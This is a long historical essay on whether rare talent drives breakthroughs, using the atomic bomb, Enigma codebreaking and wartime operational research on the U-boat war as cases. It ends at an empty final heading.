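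AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the energy per kilogram of explosives with that of TNT. Gunpowder had about 0.5 times the energy of TNT around the year 800, and the best explosive of 1942 had 1.85 times. At that rate, explosives doubled in strength every 605 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the energy of TNT, or 2,400 times the previous best. That is a little over 11 doublings, which would have taken nearly 7,000 years at the earlier rate, the figure the paper gives.

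The size of the discontinuity in years depends heavily on the assumed trend. Assuming explosives improved by a constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, the same data give a discontinuity of 3.8 million years. The 2,400-fold improvement is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any trend.

The size of the jump in explosive power is weak evidence of the scientists' ability, because it depended mostly on physics. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, so almost any working bomb would have been far more powerful than TNT. The scientists did influence when the jump came.

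The cost figures show no such jump. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton around 1920, while an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including the whole project. These estimates are weak because the price of the nuclear bomb comes from a pilot's answer to an admiral's question just before take-off, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, instead compares the cost of destroying cities. It estimates that the wartime atomic bombs, including the whole project, cost about the same as firebombing. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, the cost had fallen to roughly a tenth of that.

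A bomb's weight matters to an air force as well as its price, and atomic bombs were so light for their power that one aircraft could do the work of hundreds. But this advantage took time to build up. By a count that AI Impacts cites, the United States had built nine bombs by the summer of 1946 and detonated five, leaving four.

### Ten large jumps, and who was behind them

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists nuclear weapons among ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. The sizes of the discontinuities given below come from her group's data, and most of the explanations follow hers.

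| Event | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 8,500 in height | Unclear, but Egypt had begun building colossal stone structures |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s | 400 in size | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted a giant ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,100 in message speed | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,300 in message speed | A better cable |
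| Paris Gun, 1918 | 230 in altitude | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 350 in travel speed | Aircraft finally had enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 130 in span | New design theory and a valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | 7,000 in energy per kilogram | New physics and massive spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | 500 in delivery speed | Rockets finally had enough range |
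| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 in temperature | A new class of materials |

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended directly on recent discoveries in basic science. The bridge may be a third case, because its designers used a new theory that allowed it to be unusually thin. Physicists had thought that no material could superconduct, or carry current without resistance, above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 two researchers in Zurich found a surprising ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the following year. American and Chinese teams reached the second result independently within weeks of each other, so by then more than one place had the necessary talent.

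Brunel and Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the telegraph cables, were unusual people too. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have brought the transatlantic telegraph forward by years. But he mainly supplied money and determination after repeated failures. As with the bomb, he affected the timing of the jump in communication speed rather than its size, because any working cable would have been far faster than a ship.

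The nonstop transatlantic flight and the missile show how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of an ocean liner. Aircraft then got faster every year, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The transatlantic speed record then rose at once by all the speed aircraft had gained since 1903, without anyone needing a sudden insight that year.

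The data also provide evidence against insight as the usual cause of discontinuities. Of the 38 trends the group looked at, 16 measured features of products, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the smaller and less certain ones. The other 22, which included scientific measures such as the energy of particle accelerators, averaged 0.7. Grace leaves open whether discontinuities come from insights more often than from pushing known methods further.

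The list is a poor basis for estimating how common such jumps are. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain one. Even for nuclear weapons, there is a jump only if we measure energy per kilogram rather than per dollar. The list is more useful for studying what causes jumps, and rare scientific talent accounts for two or three cases out of ten.

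### Three young physicists repeat the design

If the bomb required rare talent, people without that talent should have struggled to repeat the work. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested something close to this between 1964 and 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the test, called the Nth Country Experiment after the worry at the time about which countries would get the bomb next.

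Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources and the laboratory's computers. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that they couldn't give away answers through their facial expressions.

They chose implosion over the gun design partly because it was a more interesting problem. The experiment was supposed to last a year and took nearly three, though they put in only about three person-years of work. In April 1967 they submitted a finished design for an imaginary test. They learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". He estimated it would have been comparable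 in power to the Hiroshima bomb.

When asked, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. He placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, a group of thousands that included very few people comparable to von Neumann. This evidence suggests that by the 1960s, designing a basic bomb no longer required the best physicists in the world.

The experiment is still an imperfect test of what Los Alamos did. The three never built anything, so they didn't have to machine plutonium or work out through testing why a component failed. Engineers learn much of that skill by practice and from one another, and it is hard to write down. Wellerstein, quoted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, would like to know whether the three followed the same path as the wartime designers or a different one. The documents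 that might settle this are still heavily censored.

The experiment also confirmed that much of the difficulty lay outside physics. Three people could produce the drawings in their spare hours, but producing the plutonium would have required industrial plants. The experiment's planners estimated that these would cost about $60 million, need several hundred staff and cost around $10 million a year to run.

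### Five countries and the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a harder test of rarity. It gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible one without testing it. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller came up with the key idea behind the modern version at Los Alamos in early 1951, after American physicists had spent years on an approach that didn't work. Four other countries then built hydrogen bombs using the same principle.

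| Country | First atomic test | First full test of a modern hydrogen bomb | Years after the American idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 2 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 5 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 7 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 16 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 17 |

(The Soviet Union had tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, but it used a different principle that was hard to scale up.)

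Espionage explains some of this speed. Historians often estimate that it saved the Soviets a year or two. Their first atomic bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, based on information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, and from other spies. It is therefore little evidence of whether Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb unaided. They probably could have, since they tested a better design of their own in 1951.

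Espionage explains less about the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas about it, but the British arrested him in February 1950, a year before Ulam and Teller worked out its key principle. Soviet physicists arrived at the same principle in early 1954. They may have learned something from the fallout of American tests, which carries chemical traces of the weapon that produced it, but historians still argue about how much. There was at least one other possible leak. In January 1953 the American physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train, and nobody ever found it. No evidence has emerged that it reached Moscow.

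British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but an American law of 1946 ended their access to American nuclear weapons research. They seem to have worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb largely for themselves, with hints from Soviet fallout. The Soviet Union helped China with its atomic programme until about 1960 but, as far as we know, did not tell it how to make a hydrogen bomb. Chinese accounts credit the physicist Yu Min, whose team found a workable design in 1965.

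A good idea can also go unused because colleagues don't recognise that it is right. According to French participants, the engineer Michel Carayol had the right idea for a hydrogen bomb in early 1967, but his colleagues did not take it up until a British official hinted that autumn that it was correct. France took more than eight years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while China, a much poorer country with far fewer physicists, took less than three. Differences in priorities and organisation must explain much of that gap.

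How many of these count as independent discoveries depends on how much weight one gives to hints. The Soviet, British and Chinese cases all have a reasonable claim to independence, and the French case has a partial one. Either way, no government that made a determined attempt failed for lack of clever enough people, since such people were rare but large countries generally had enough of them.

The American lead still lasted four years for the atomic bomb and three for the hydrogen bomb, at least as long as the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive with advanced AI. Neither lead gave the United States control over the Soviet Union. That might have been by choice, but in the first years it was also because the United States had very few bombs.

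### How often scientists make the same discovery

Sociologists have long collected cases in which several people made the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, including calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. They argued that inventions become nearly inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge and somebody wants the result. In 1961 Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had five or more.

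Such lists seem to show that no individual matters much, but chance alone would produce similar numbers. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 with 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples in a tree. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the expected number of apples with *k* hands on them is

1,000 × *e*⁻¹ / *k*!

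This gives 184 apples with two hands on them, 61 with three, 15 with four and about 4 with five or more. Except at the end, that is close to Merton's counts. The formula also gives 368 apples that one man grabs alone and 368 that nobody touches. If discovery works like this, multiples are common, and yet more than a third of the available ideas go unfound at any given time. An additional very able person could then find things that everyone else would have missed for a while. (The excess of discoveries with five or more discoverers suggests that some ideas were much easier to find than others, which the apples leave out.)

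Another problem with both lists is that "the same discovery" is a loose description. Two inventors of a steamboat may have built quite different boats. The lists also omit discoveries that nobody duplicated because everyone else stopped looking after the first publication.

Merton thought genius was compatible with his results. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that it took about 30 other scientists between them to match him. By this account, a genius does alone what many others would have done separately, usually somewhat later. Those 30 scientists aren't directly comparable to the roughly 2,500 competent colleagues that the imaginary physicist at the start was worth, because they included people such as Hermann von Helmholtz and were hardly typical physicists.

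Some discoveries behind the bomb were easier to repeat than others. In the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York found within weeks of each other that fission releases extra neutrons. The Frisch–Peierls estimate took longer to repeat, even though physicists everywhere had read the same journals. The Americans needed the British report to prompt them, and the German army's estimate came nearly two years after the memorandum, a long delay in wartime.

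### What the first team didn't know

Every later team knew that a bomb was possible, an advantage that Los Alamos lacked. Dobson and his colleagues acknowledged this in their report. They also had two decades of research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published after 1943. Their success is evidence of how hard the design was for people who knew that an answer existed, but not of how hard it was to find the first time.

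Heisenberg's behaviour at Farm Hall suggests how much it helps to know that a bomb can be built. On the evening of the Hiroshima announcement, he still thought a bomb would need a ton of uranium. Eight days later, with no new data except what was in the news, he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture that got the main points roughly right. He had worked on uranium for much of the war without managing this, or at least without showing that he had. From the news, he learned that his first answer was wrong and that a better one existed.

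Knowing that a bomb can work also changes what governments will pay for. Suppose a bomb is worth $10 billion to a government and costs $2 billion to develop. The project is worth starting only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. In 1940 few physicists would have put it that high, which is why the memorandum mattered so much. A country that starts after another has succeeded knows that the physics works and has to worry only about its own engineering.

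In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov concluded that American and British physicists were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too. After the United States bombed Hiroshima three years later, everyone knew that a bomb would work.

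## Breaking Enigma: a few inventors and a large workforce

Los Alamos had to solve its main design problem only once, but the codebreakers reading Germany's secret radio messages had to start again every midnight, when the Germans changed the settings of their Enigma cipher machines. This makes it easier to separate the work of the few inventors who found the methods from that of the thousands of people who applied them every day.

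### How the machine worked

Enigma looked like a typewriter with 26 lamps in place of paper. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, where cables swapped pairs of letters, and then through three rotors, whose wiring scrambled the alphabet. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by a different route to light the lamp for the cipher letter. The right-hand rotor turned one step with each key press, so typing the same letter twice usually gave two different cipher letters. A recipient with an identically set machine typed in the cipher letters and read the original message from the lamps.

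Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, works out how many settings the wartime codebreakers typically faced. The Germans could choose and order three rotors out of five in 60 ways and start them in 26³, or 17,576, positions. Ten cables could join the letters on the plugboard in about 151 trillion ways. The rings that controlled when one rotor turned the next had 676 positions that mattered. The total is

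60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 × 676 ≈ 10²³.

The Germans trusted this number too much. A simple cipher that always replaces each letter with the same other letter has 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible keys, yet puzzle solvers break it by hand by looking for the most common letters. Counting letters didn't work against Enigma, but most of its keys came from the plugboard, and codebreakers twice found ways to avoid searching through the plugboard's settings.

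The reflector also caused a weakness. Because the current always returned by a different route, Enigma could never encrypt a letter as itself.

### Rejewski's equations

Polish codebreakers noticed in 1928 that the German army had switched to a cipher machine, but they made no progress against it for four years. In 1932 their Cipher Bureau hired three young mathematicians. By early 1933 one of them, Marian Rejewski, had worked out the machine's wiring without ever having seen it.

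*An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (Rejewski, 1980) describes the method. For each message, the German operator chose three letters as a key and encrypted them twice at the start, using the basic setting shared by everyone that day. In each message, the first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same letter of the key. In Rejewski's example, three messages began *dmq vbn*, *von puy* and *puc fmq*. Reading from first letter to fourth, *d* leads to *v*, *v* to *p*, and *p* to *f*. With about 80 messages from one day, he could continue these chains through the whole alphabet until they closed into loops.

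He then treated each part of the machine as a permutation, meaning a rearrangement of the alphabet. What Enigma did to the first letter of a message was

*A* = *S P N P*⁻¹ *Q P N*⁻¹ *P*⁻¹ *S*⁻¹,

where *S* is the plugboard, *N* the right-hand rotor, *Q* everything to the left of that rotor and *P* a turn of one step. Similar equations held for the next five letters. He could work out the left-hand sides from the loops, with some guesses about lazy operators who chose keys like *jjj*, but *S*, *N* and *Q* were all unknown.

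In December 1932, Rejewski received tables that included one of the unknowns, the plugboard settings *S*. They came from documents that Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a spy in the German cipher agency, had sold to French intelligence. Rejewski could then solve for *N*, the wiring of the right-hand rotor. The Germans changed the order of the rotors from time to time, so each one was eventually on the right. He also had to guess how the plugboard connected to the rotors, and found that the Germans had used alphabetical order. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the US National Security Agency, the British were astonished to hear this because they had never tried it.

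Rejewski didn't know whether he could have solved the equations without the stolen tables. He thought another method would have worked in principle, but it needed messages from two days with nearly the same rotor settings. He expected to find such a pair only once in several hundred days. But the French had the same documents and didn't break the machine, so they weren't enough by themselves.

Even after they knew the wiring, the Poles had to find each day's settings. Rejewski realised that the plugboard changed which letters appeared in his loops but not how long the loops were. The lengths depended only on the rotors, which at that time had 6 × 17,576, or 105,456, possible settings. He could therefore ignore the plugboard, which then had six cables and about 100 billion arrangements, too many to search. The Poles built a device to measure the loops at every rotor setting and catalogued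 the results, which was a long clerical job. They could then look up each day's pattern in the catalogue.

The Germans stopped using a shared basic setting in September 1938, which made the catalogue useless. The Poles replaced it with stacks of perforated sheets and an electrical machine called the *bomba*, which found settings within two hours. Then the Germans gave their operators two more rotors to choose from. Rejewski worked out the new wiring, but there were now 60 possible rotor orders instead of six, and the Cipher Bureau couldn't build ten times as much machinery. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded, the Poles gave the British and French everything they had on Enigma.

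### Sliding a guess along a message

Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, two Cambridge mathematicians, joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park when war broke out. The Polish machine depended on how operators sent their message keys, and Turing saw that the Germans could change this procedure again. He designed the *bombe*, a machine that instead used a *crib*, a guess at part of the original text. One crib came from a weather station on the Bay of Biscay that began its report with the same words every evening.

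Wilcox gives an example in English. Two aircraft have just attacked a U-boat, a German submarine, whose captain is called Markworth. An analyst guesses that his report contains the words "Markworth attacked by two pursuit planes", with an X for each space. Here are the first 18 letters of the guess at three of the ten places where it could start:

```
Ciphertext  VWHCDIUGHLUVFAOBXEWNAGZ
Start 1     MARKWORTHXATTACKED
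Start 4        MARKWORTHXATTACKED
Start 6          MARKWORTHXATTACKED
```

In the first position, the H at the end of "Markworth" falls under another H. In the fourth, the first A of "attacked" falls under another A. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so both positions are wrong. The full 41-letter guess clashes at every position except the sixth. A wrong position has roughly a (25/26)⁴¹, or 20 percent, chance of avoiding a clash. For the nine letters of "Markworth" alone, the chance is 70 percent, so long guesses were much more useful.

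The bombe then looked for the rotor setting. With the guess in the sixth position, H and K are paired at its fourth letter, A and H at its ninth, and A and K at its sixteenth, which makes a loop from A to H to K and back to A. If the plugboard joins A to Q, the wiring at a given rotor setting determines which letter is joined to H. That letter determines which one is joined to K, which in turn determines which one is joined to A. If the result isn't Q, the plugboard can't join A to Q at that rotor setting. If all 26 possibilities for A fail, the rotor setting is impossible.

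The bombe therefore had to search only 60 × 17,576 rotor settings, about a million. One loop ruled out too few of them. Even with two loops through A, each of the 26 suppositions has about a 1 in 26² chance of passing both tests by luck, so about one wrong setting in 26 survives, or some 40,000. Welchman eliminated most of these by using the fact that if the plugboard joins A to E, it must also join E to A. He designed a board of wires that applied this to every letter at once, which left only a few settings to check by hand. Harold Keen, an engineer at British Tabulating Machines, turned both men's ideas into equipment, and the first working bombe arrived in August 1940.

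### Clerks, typists and operators

Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In a 1993 talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, he said that Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944. (*Ultra* was the code name for intelligence from important enemy ciphers.) At one point the Germans ran about 50 separate Enigma networks, each with its own key. The keys changed daily, so solving one network's key for a given day did not reveal its key for the next day or the key for any other network.

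Radio operators had to intercept the messages, and other staff typed, translated and indexed them. Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service ran the bombes. According to Wilcox, they needed 35 to 50 minutes to set up a new problem and another ten for each change of rotors. British Tabulating Machines built about 210 bombes, each weighing a ton. The US Navy later built 121 more for about $6 million, and 700 people operated them while 135 maintained them.

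In October 1941 this workforce was too small. Turing, Welchman and two senior colleagues, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, bypassed their superiors and wrote to the prime minister. Their *Letter to Winston Churchill* (reprinted in 2004) says that they had plenty of bombes but not enough people. The section that used punched-card machines to help find naval keys had stopped working at night, which delayed the keys by at least twelve hours every day. It needed about twenty untrained clerks to resume night work. Since May, Bletchley had also been unable to decode all the messages intercepted in the Middle East because it was short of about twenty typists. Codebreakers were checking the bombes' results themselves because the Wrens promised in July had not arrived, though the four men admitted that this hadn't yet caused delays.

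Churchill told his chief military assistant to "make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". The reply of 18 November, reproduced in The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park*, reported that labour was arriving rapidly. Churchill may not deserve all the credit, as the historian Thomas Cheetham treats the codebreakers' letter as only part of a wider story in Bletchley Park's podcast *Action This Day* (2021).

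People who ask for staff have a reason to exaggerate, but these requests were small and specific. A shortage of clerks was limiting output in October 1941, and twenty clerks would have done more for the naval keys that autumn than another mathematician of Turing's ability. The marginal return to intelligence was therefore low for a time, even at Bletchley. But clerks were still much easier to replace than inventors. A government could find twenty clerks within weeks once somebody important ordered it to, but it couldn't have found a second Rejewski that way in 1931.

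### Ten months without the U-boats' messages

The German navy used Enigma more carefully than the air force did. Its operators chose from eight rotors and encoded many messages with a codebook before encrypting them. Hinsley recalled that, even with the bombes, the British could break only the air force keys until they had captured some material. They recovered the three extra rotors from U-boats in 1940 and codebooks from U-110 in May 1941. From June they read U-boat messages with little delay.

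In February 1942 the U-boats started using a fourth rotor. Bletchley already knew its wiring, because the previous December an operator had mistakenly sent a message with four rotors and then repeated it with three. But the fourth rotor multiplied the number of starting positions by 26, and the existing bombes couldn't search them. The codebreakers were as able as before, but they lacked suitable machines and reliable cribs, and they couldn't solve the U-boat key again until December 1942.

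Documents from a sinking submarine let the codebreakers read U-boat messages again. On 30 October 1942 the crew of the British ship HMS *Petard* forced U-559 to the surface off Egypt. Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier climbed inside and handed out documents, then drowned when it sank. The documents included a codebook for short weather reports, which supplied cribs. On 13 December the codebreakers discovered that U-boats sent these reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, because weather stations on shore had only three-rotor machines. The ordinary bombes could therefore find the settings of the first three rotors, leaving only 26 positions of the fourth to try.

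This success was also fragile. On 10 March 1943 the Germans introduced a new edition of the weather codebook. The codebreakers recovered after nine days, using another book from U-559, but by the end of June they needed four-rotor bombes to break in. The British bombes performed poorly, but the American ones worked well, and by the spring of 1944 they had cut the average delay in finding a day's settings to twelve hours.

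The British had first read U-boat messages for about eight months, until Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, added the fourth rotor. He did so even though German experts assured him that nobody could break Enigma. With proof that they were wrong, he would probably have made bigger changes. Unlike an atomic bomb, this advantage depended on the enemy not knowing about it. To protect it, the British sent aircraft to fly over ships whose positions they already knew, so that the aircraft would appear to have found them. German codebreakers were also capable, and were reading the Allies' convoy cipher for part of the same period.

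### How much it shortened the war

In a 1993 talk, Hinsley estimated that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. Later in the talk he was less definite, saying that without it the war would have been something like two years longer, perhaps three, possibly four.

Hinsley (1992) had set out much of the argument a year earlier, in a lecture also called *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. In the four months to June 1941, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Once the British could read the messages and steer convoys away, the average fell to 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships, allowing for the growing number of U-boats at sea. Ultra also helped the British sink the supply ships of Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa. Hinsley thought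 that without these successes the Allies might have had to delay the Normandy invasion from 1944 to 1946.

Sinkings also fell because Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean, although Hinsley credits Ultra with forcing that move too. He also recognised that radar, aircraft and stronger escorts contributed to the U-boats' final defeat in 1943. When an audience member raised the atomic bomb in 1993, Hinsley agreed that the Allies might well have used it on Germany. The first bombs were ready three months after Germany's actual surrender, so an extra four years of war seems doubtful, although the United States would have had very few bombs at first.

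John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that grew out of Bletchley, thinks the public overrates the codebreakers. In the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* (2020), he calls Bletchley important but "not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". He added in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline that intelligence can't win a war without force. The battle of Crete supports his view, because Ultra gave the British full details of the German invasion plan in May 1941 and they still lost the island, though the Germans suffered heavy losses. Hinsley would have accepted much of this, since he believed the Allies would have won eventually without Ultra. Codebreaking helped, but it is much less certain how many years it took off the war.

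### How rare the talent was

Enigma supports the second step of the claim, that breakthroughs keep benefiting from extra ability. In a few months, Rejewski solved a problem that extra clerks couldn't have solved. His own bureau had failed at it for four years, and the French had failed despite their documents.

The third step, that the necessary talent is rare and gathered in one place, fits less well. Rejewski's team had three mathematicians. Welchman independently reinvented the Poles' perforated sheets before he learned of them, so at least two people could make that discovery. Codes and Ciphers' *Virtual Bletchley Park* notes that Poland was the only country at the time to try a mathematical approach. Britain and France had excellent mathematicians in 1932 but hadn't put them to work on Enigma, so the shortage may have been of employers who thought to ask them.

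Bletchley gathered many able people and needed them each time the Germans changed the machine or its procedures. Between those changes, the number of messages it read depended mainly on how many operators, clerks and bombes it had.

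## Scientists in the Atlantic war: large gains in everyday operations

Bletchley's mathematicians were most valuable when an existing method stopped working. Other scientists spent the war studying methods the armed forces already used every day, and some found gains far larger than the filing clerk's 11 percent. Their work, called *operational research*, is the strongest historical evidence against the idea that extra intelligence adds little to operations. The scientists collected records of how crews used their weapons, worked out why the results were good or bad, and recommended changes in procedure.

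The physicist Patrick Blackett described the method in a 1941 note, which appears in the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). A scientist might study six months of air attacks on submarines, explain the results from the weapons' known performance, and then look for better tactics. Blackett hoped that thinking in numbers would help avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that fought Germany's U-boats. The command's research section never had more than about 25 members. Six of them were, or later became, Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science.

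### Depth charges that exploded too deep

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that explode underwater. An attack on a visible U-boat had a 2 or 3 percent chance of sinking it in 1941 and about a 40 percent chance by 1944.

E. J. Williams, a physicist in the section, analysed the attacks made up to August 1941. Aircrews had usually set their charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down. According to the Naval Submarine League, they did so because the aircraft arrived on average about 50 seconds after the U-boat disappeared, which gave it time to dive that far. But the U-boat could also have turned in any direction by then, so the crew no longer knew where to aim.

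Williams found that in about 40 percent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Crews knew where these U-boats were, but the charges exploded far below them and were lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet. He estimated that a U-boat in this group was about ten times as important a target as one that had been submerged for longer. The planners had prepared for the average U-boat, which was nearly impossible to hit. A charge big enough to destroy a surfaced U-boat from 100 feet down was impractical, according to Lancaster University, so the scientists proposed a shallower setting.

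The improvement took longer in Britain than popular accounts suggest. HistoryNet, describing the American version, says that changing the setting from 75 to 25 feet "instantly" made attacks five times as lethal. But Britain's existing detonators didn't work shallower than 100 feet, and one that worked at 25 feet didn't appear until July 1942. By then Coastal Command also had charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive. The chance of catching a U-boat inside the lethal sphere rises with the cube of the sphere's radius, so a radius 20 percent larger would raise it by about 73 percent. Because the two improvements arrived within months of each other, we can't tell from the rise in the kill rate how much the depth setting contributed.

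The section later used photographs to check the crews' aim. Crews believed they missed by about 20 yards along the line of flight, but the photographs showed 50 to 60. Many had followed their training and aimed ahead of the U-boat to allow for its movement, but they aimed too far ahead. The scientists calculated that dropping the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36 would raise the kill rate from 19 to 26 percent of attacks. Coastal Command adopted the new spacing in March 1943.

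### Fewer and larger convoys

In January 1942 Blackett moved to the Admiralty, which ran the navy. His group there compared the losses of convoys, the groups of merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic escorted by warships. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history website, convoys of fewer than 40 ships (32 on average) had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while larger ones (54 on average) had lost 1.1 percent.

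Geometry explains part of this. Suppose that two convoys of 40 ships, each with six escorts, merge into one. The new convoy covers twice the area, but its perimeter is only about 41 percent longer, because perimeter grows with the square root of area. Each of the twelve escorts therefore has about 29 percent less perimeter to guard.

The number of ships lost per attack hardly depends on the size of the convoy. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards to the side, can cross only three or four columns of ships, however many more lie beyond. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy study, covers 114 convoys in the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Those with 10 to 29 ships lost 0.9 ships on average, and those with 50 to 69 lost 1.0. A ship in the larger convoys therefore faced about a third of the danger faced by a ship in the smaller ones.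 If the two imaginary convoys would each have lost one ship, merging them cuts the loss from two ships out of 80 to one, before counting the benefit of the closer escorts.

By Blackett's percentages, small convoys lost about 0.8 ships each and large ones about 0.6. If both had lost 0.8, the large convoys' loss rate would have been 1.5 percent. The actual rate was 1.1 percent, and the remaining difference could be due to better protection or to chance, because a few disasters caused many of the losses. *Convoys*, a table of wartime sailings, shows 15 ships sunk in the 14 North Atlantic convoys that arrived in January 1943. One of those convoys, ONS 154, lost 14 ships to a pack of 18 U-boats, according to *Numbers are Essential*.

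Larger convoys also slowed deliveries, since ships had to wait longer in port while the convoys assembled. In an example from the US Navy study, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90. The full cycle grows from 25 days to 30, so each surviving ship delivers about 17 percent less cargo over time. Larger convoys were worth using only while U-boats were sinking many ships.

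### White paint and flying schedules

Early in the war, at least 60 percent of the U-boats that aircraft sighted had seen the aircraft first. The RAF painted the undersides of its bombers matt black, which stood out against a bright sky. White was better, though even a perfectly white underside would look dark, because the light reflected from the sea is only about a twentieth as strong as the light from an overcast sky. By the end of 1941 Coastal Command's aircraft were white underneath. The scientists encouraged this change but didn't start it, since one of the Command's groups had asked to use light blue paint that spring. The Air Ministry gives no figure for how much the paint helped.

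Flying schedules provide a cleaner test, because the section changed how a squadron used its aircraft without giving it new ones. A team supervised by the biologist Cecil Gordon found that a squadron could have too many aircraft ready to fly, since a serviceable aircraft on the ground was idle and so were its mechanics. In a trial with No. 502 Squadron, the team added one flight per suitable day until at least one aircraft was always waiting for a mechanic. This schedule kept the mechanics, whose labour was the bottleneck, fully employed.

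In three of the trial's five months, the squadron flew 61 percent more per aircraft than its own previous record. The maintenance organisation had changed little. The trial covered only one squadron, and people sometimes work harder when scientists are watching, but the result is good evidence of a large gain in routine work.

Sometimes the useful advice was to leave a procedure alone. Merchant ships kept their anti-aircraft guns, even though the guns seldom shot anything down and so seemed wasteful. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* reports that firing at a level bomber cut a ship's chance of being sunk from 25 to 10 percent, probably by spoiling the bomber's aim.

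### Looking for factors of three

*Methods of Operations Research* (1951), a textbook by Philip Morse and George Kimball, describes how they did similar work for the US Navy. When they first studied an operation, they worked only to the nearest *hemibel*. A hemibel is half a bel, the engineering term for a tenfold ratio, so it is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. They compared the actual result with the best that theory allowed and looked for a cause if the two differed by more than a factor of about three. If the gap was smaller, they expected little from changing the details. Such rough figures were good enough because neglected operations often left room for gains of threefold or more.

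Coastal Command made a similar comparison for its patrols. The expected number of sightings is the hours flown, times the aircraft's speed, times the width of the strip it searches, times the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile. In an invented example, aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour and should see everything within five miles on either side, so they cover 1.2 million square miles. With two surfaced U-boats per 100,000 square miles, they should make 24 sightings. If they make 15, the shortfall may only mean that someone overestimated the number of U-boats, but if they make four, something is probably wrong.

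Tired crews were one possible cause. The section found that radar operators performed best after about 15 minutes and poorly after 40, while the average watch lasted well over an hour. Coastal Command began changing operators every 45 minutes.

The hemibel rule also skews the record toward large gains. Scientists who skip any operation that is already close to its best will report larger gains, on average, than they would have achieved on operations chosen at random.

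### How much credit the scientists deserve

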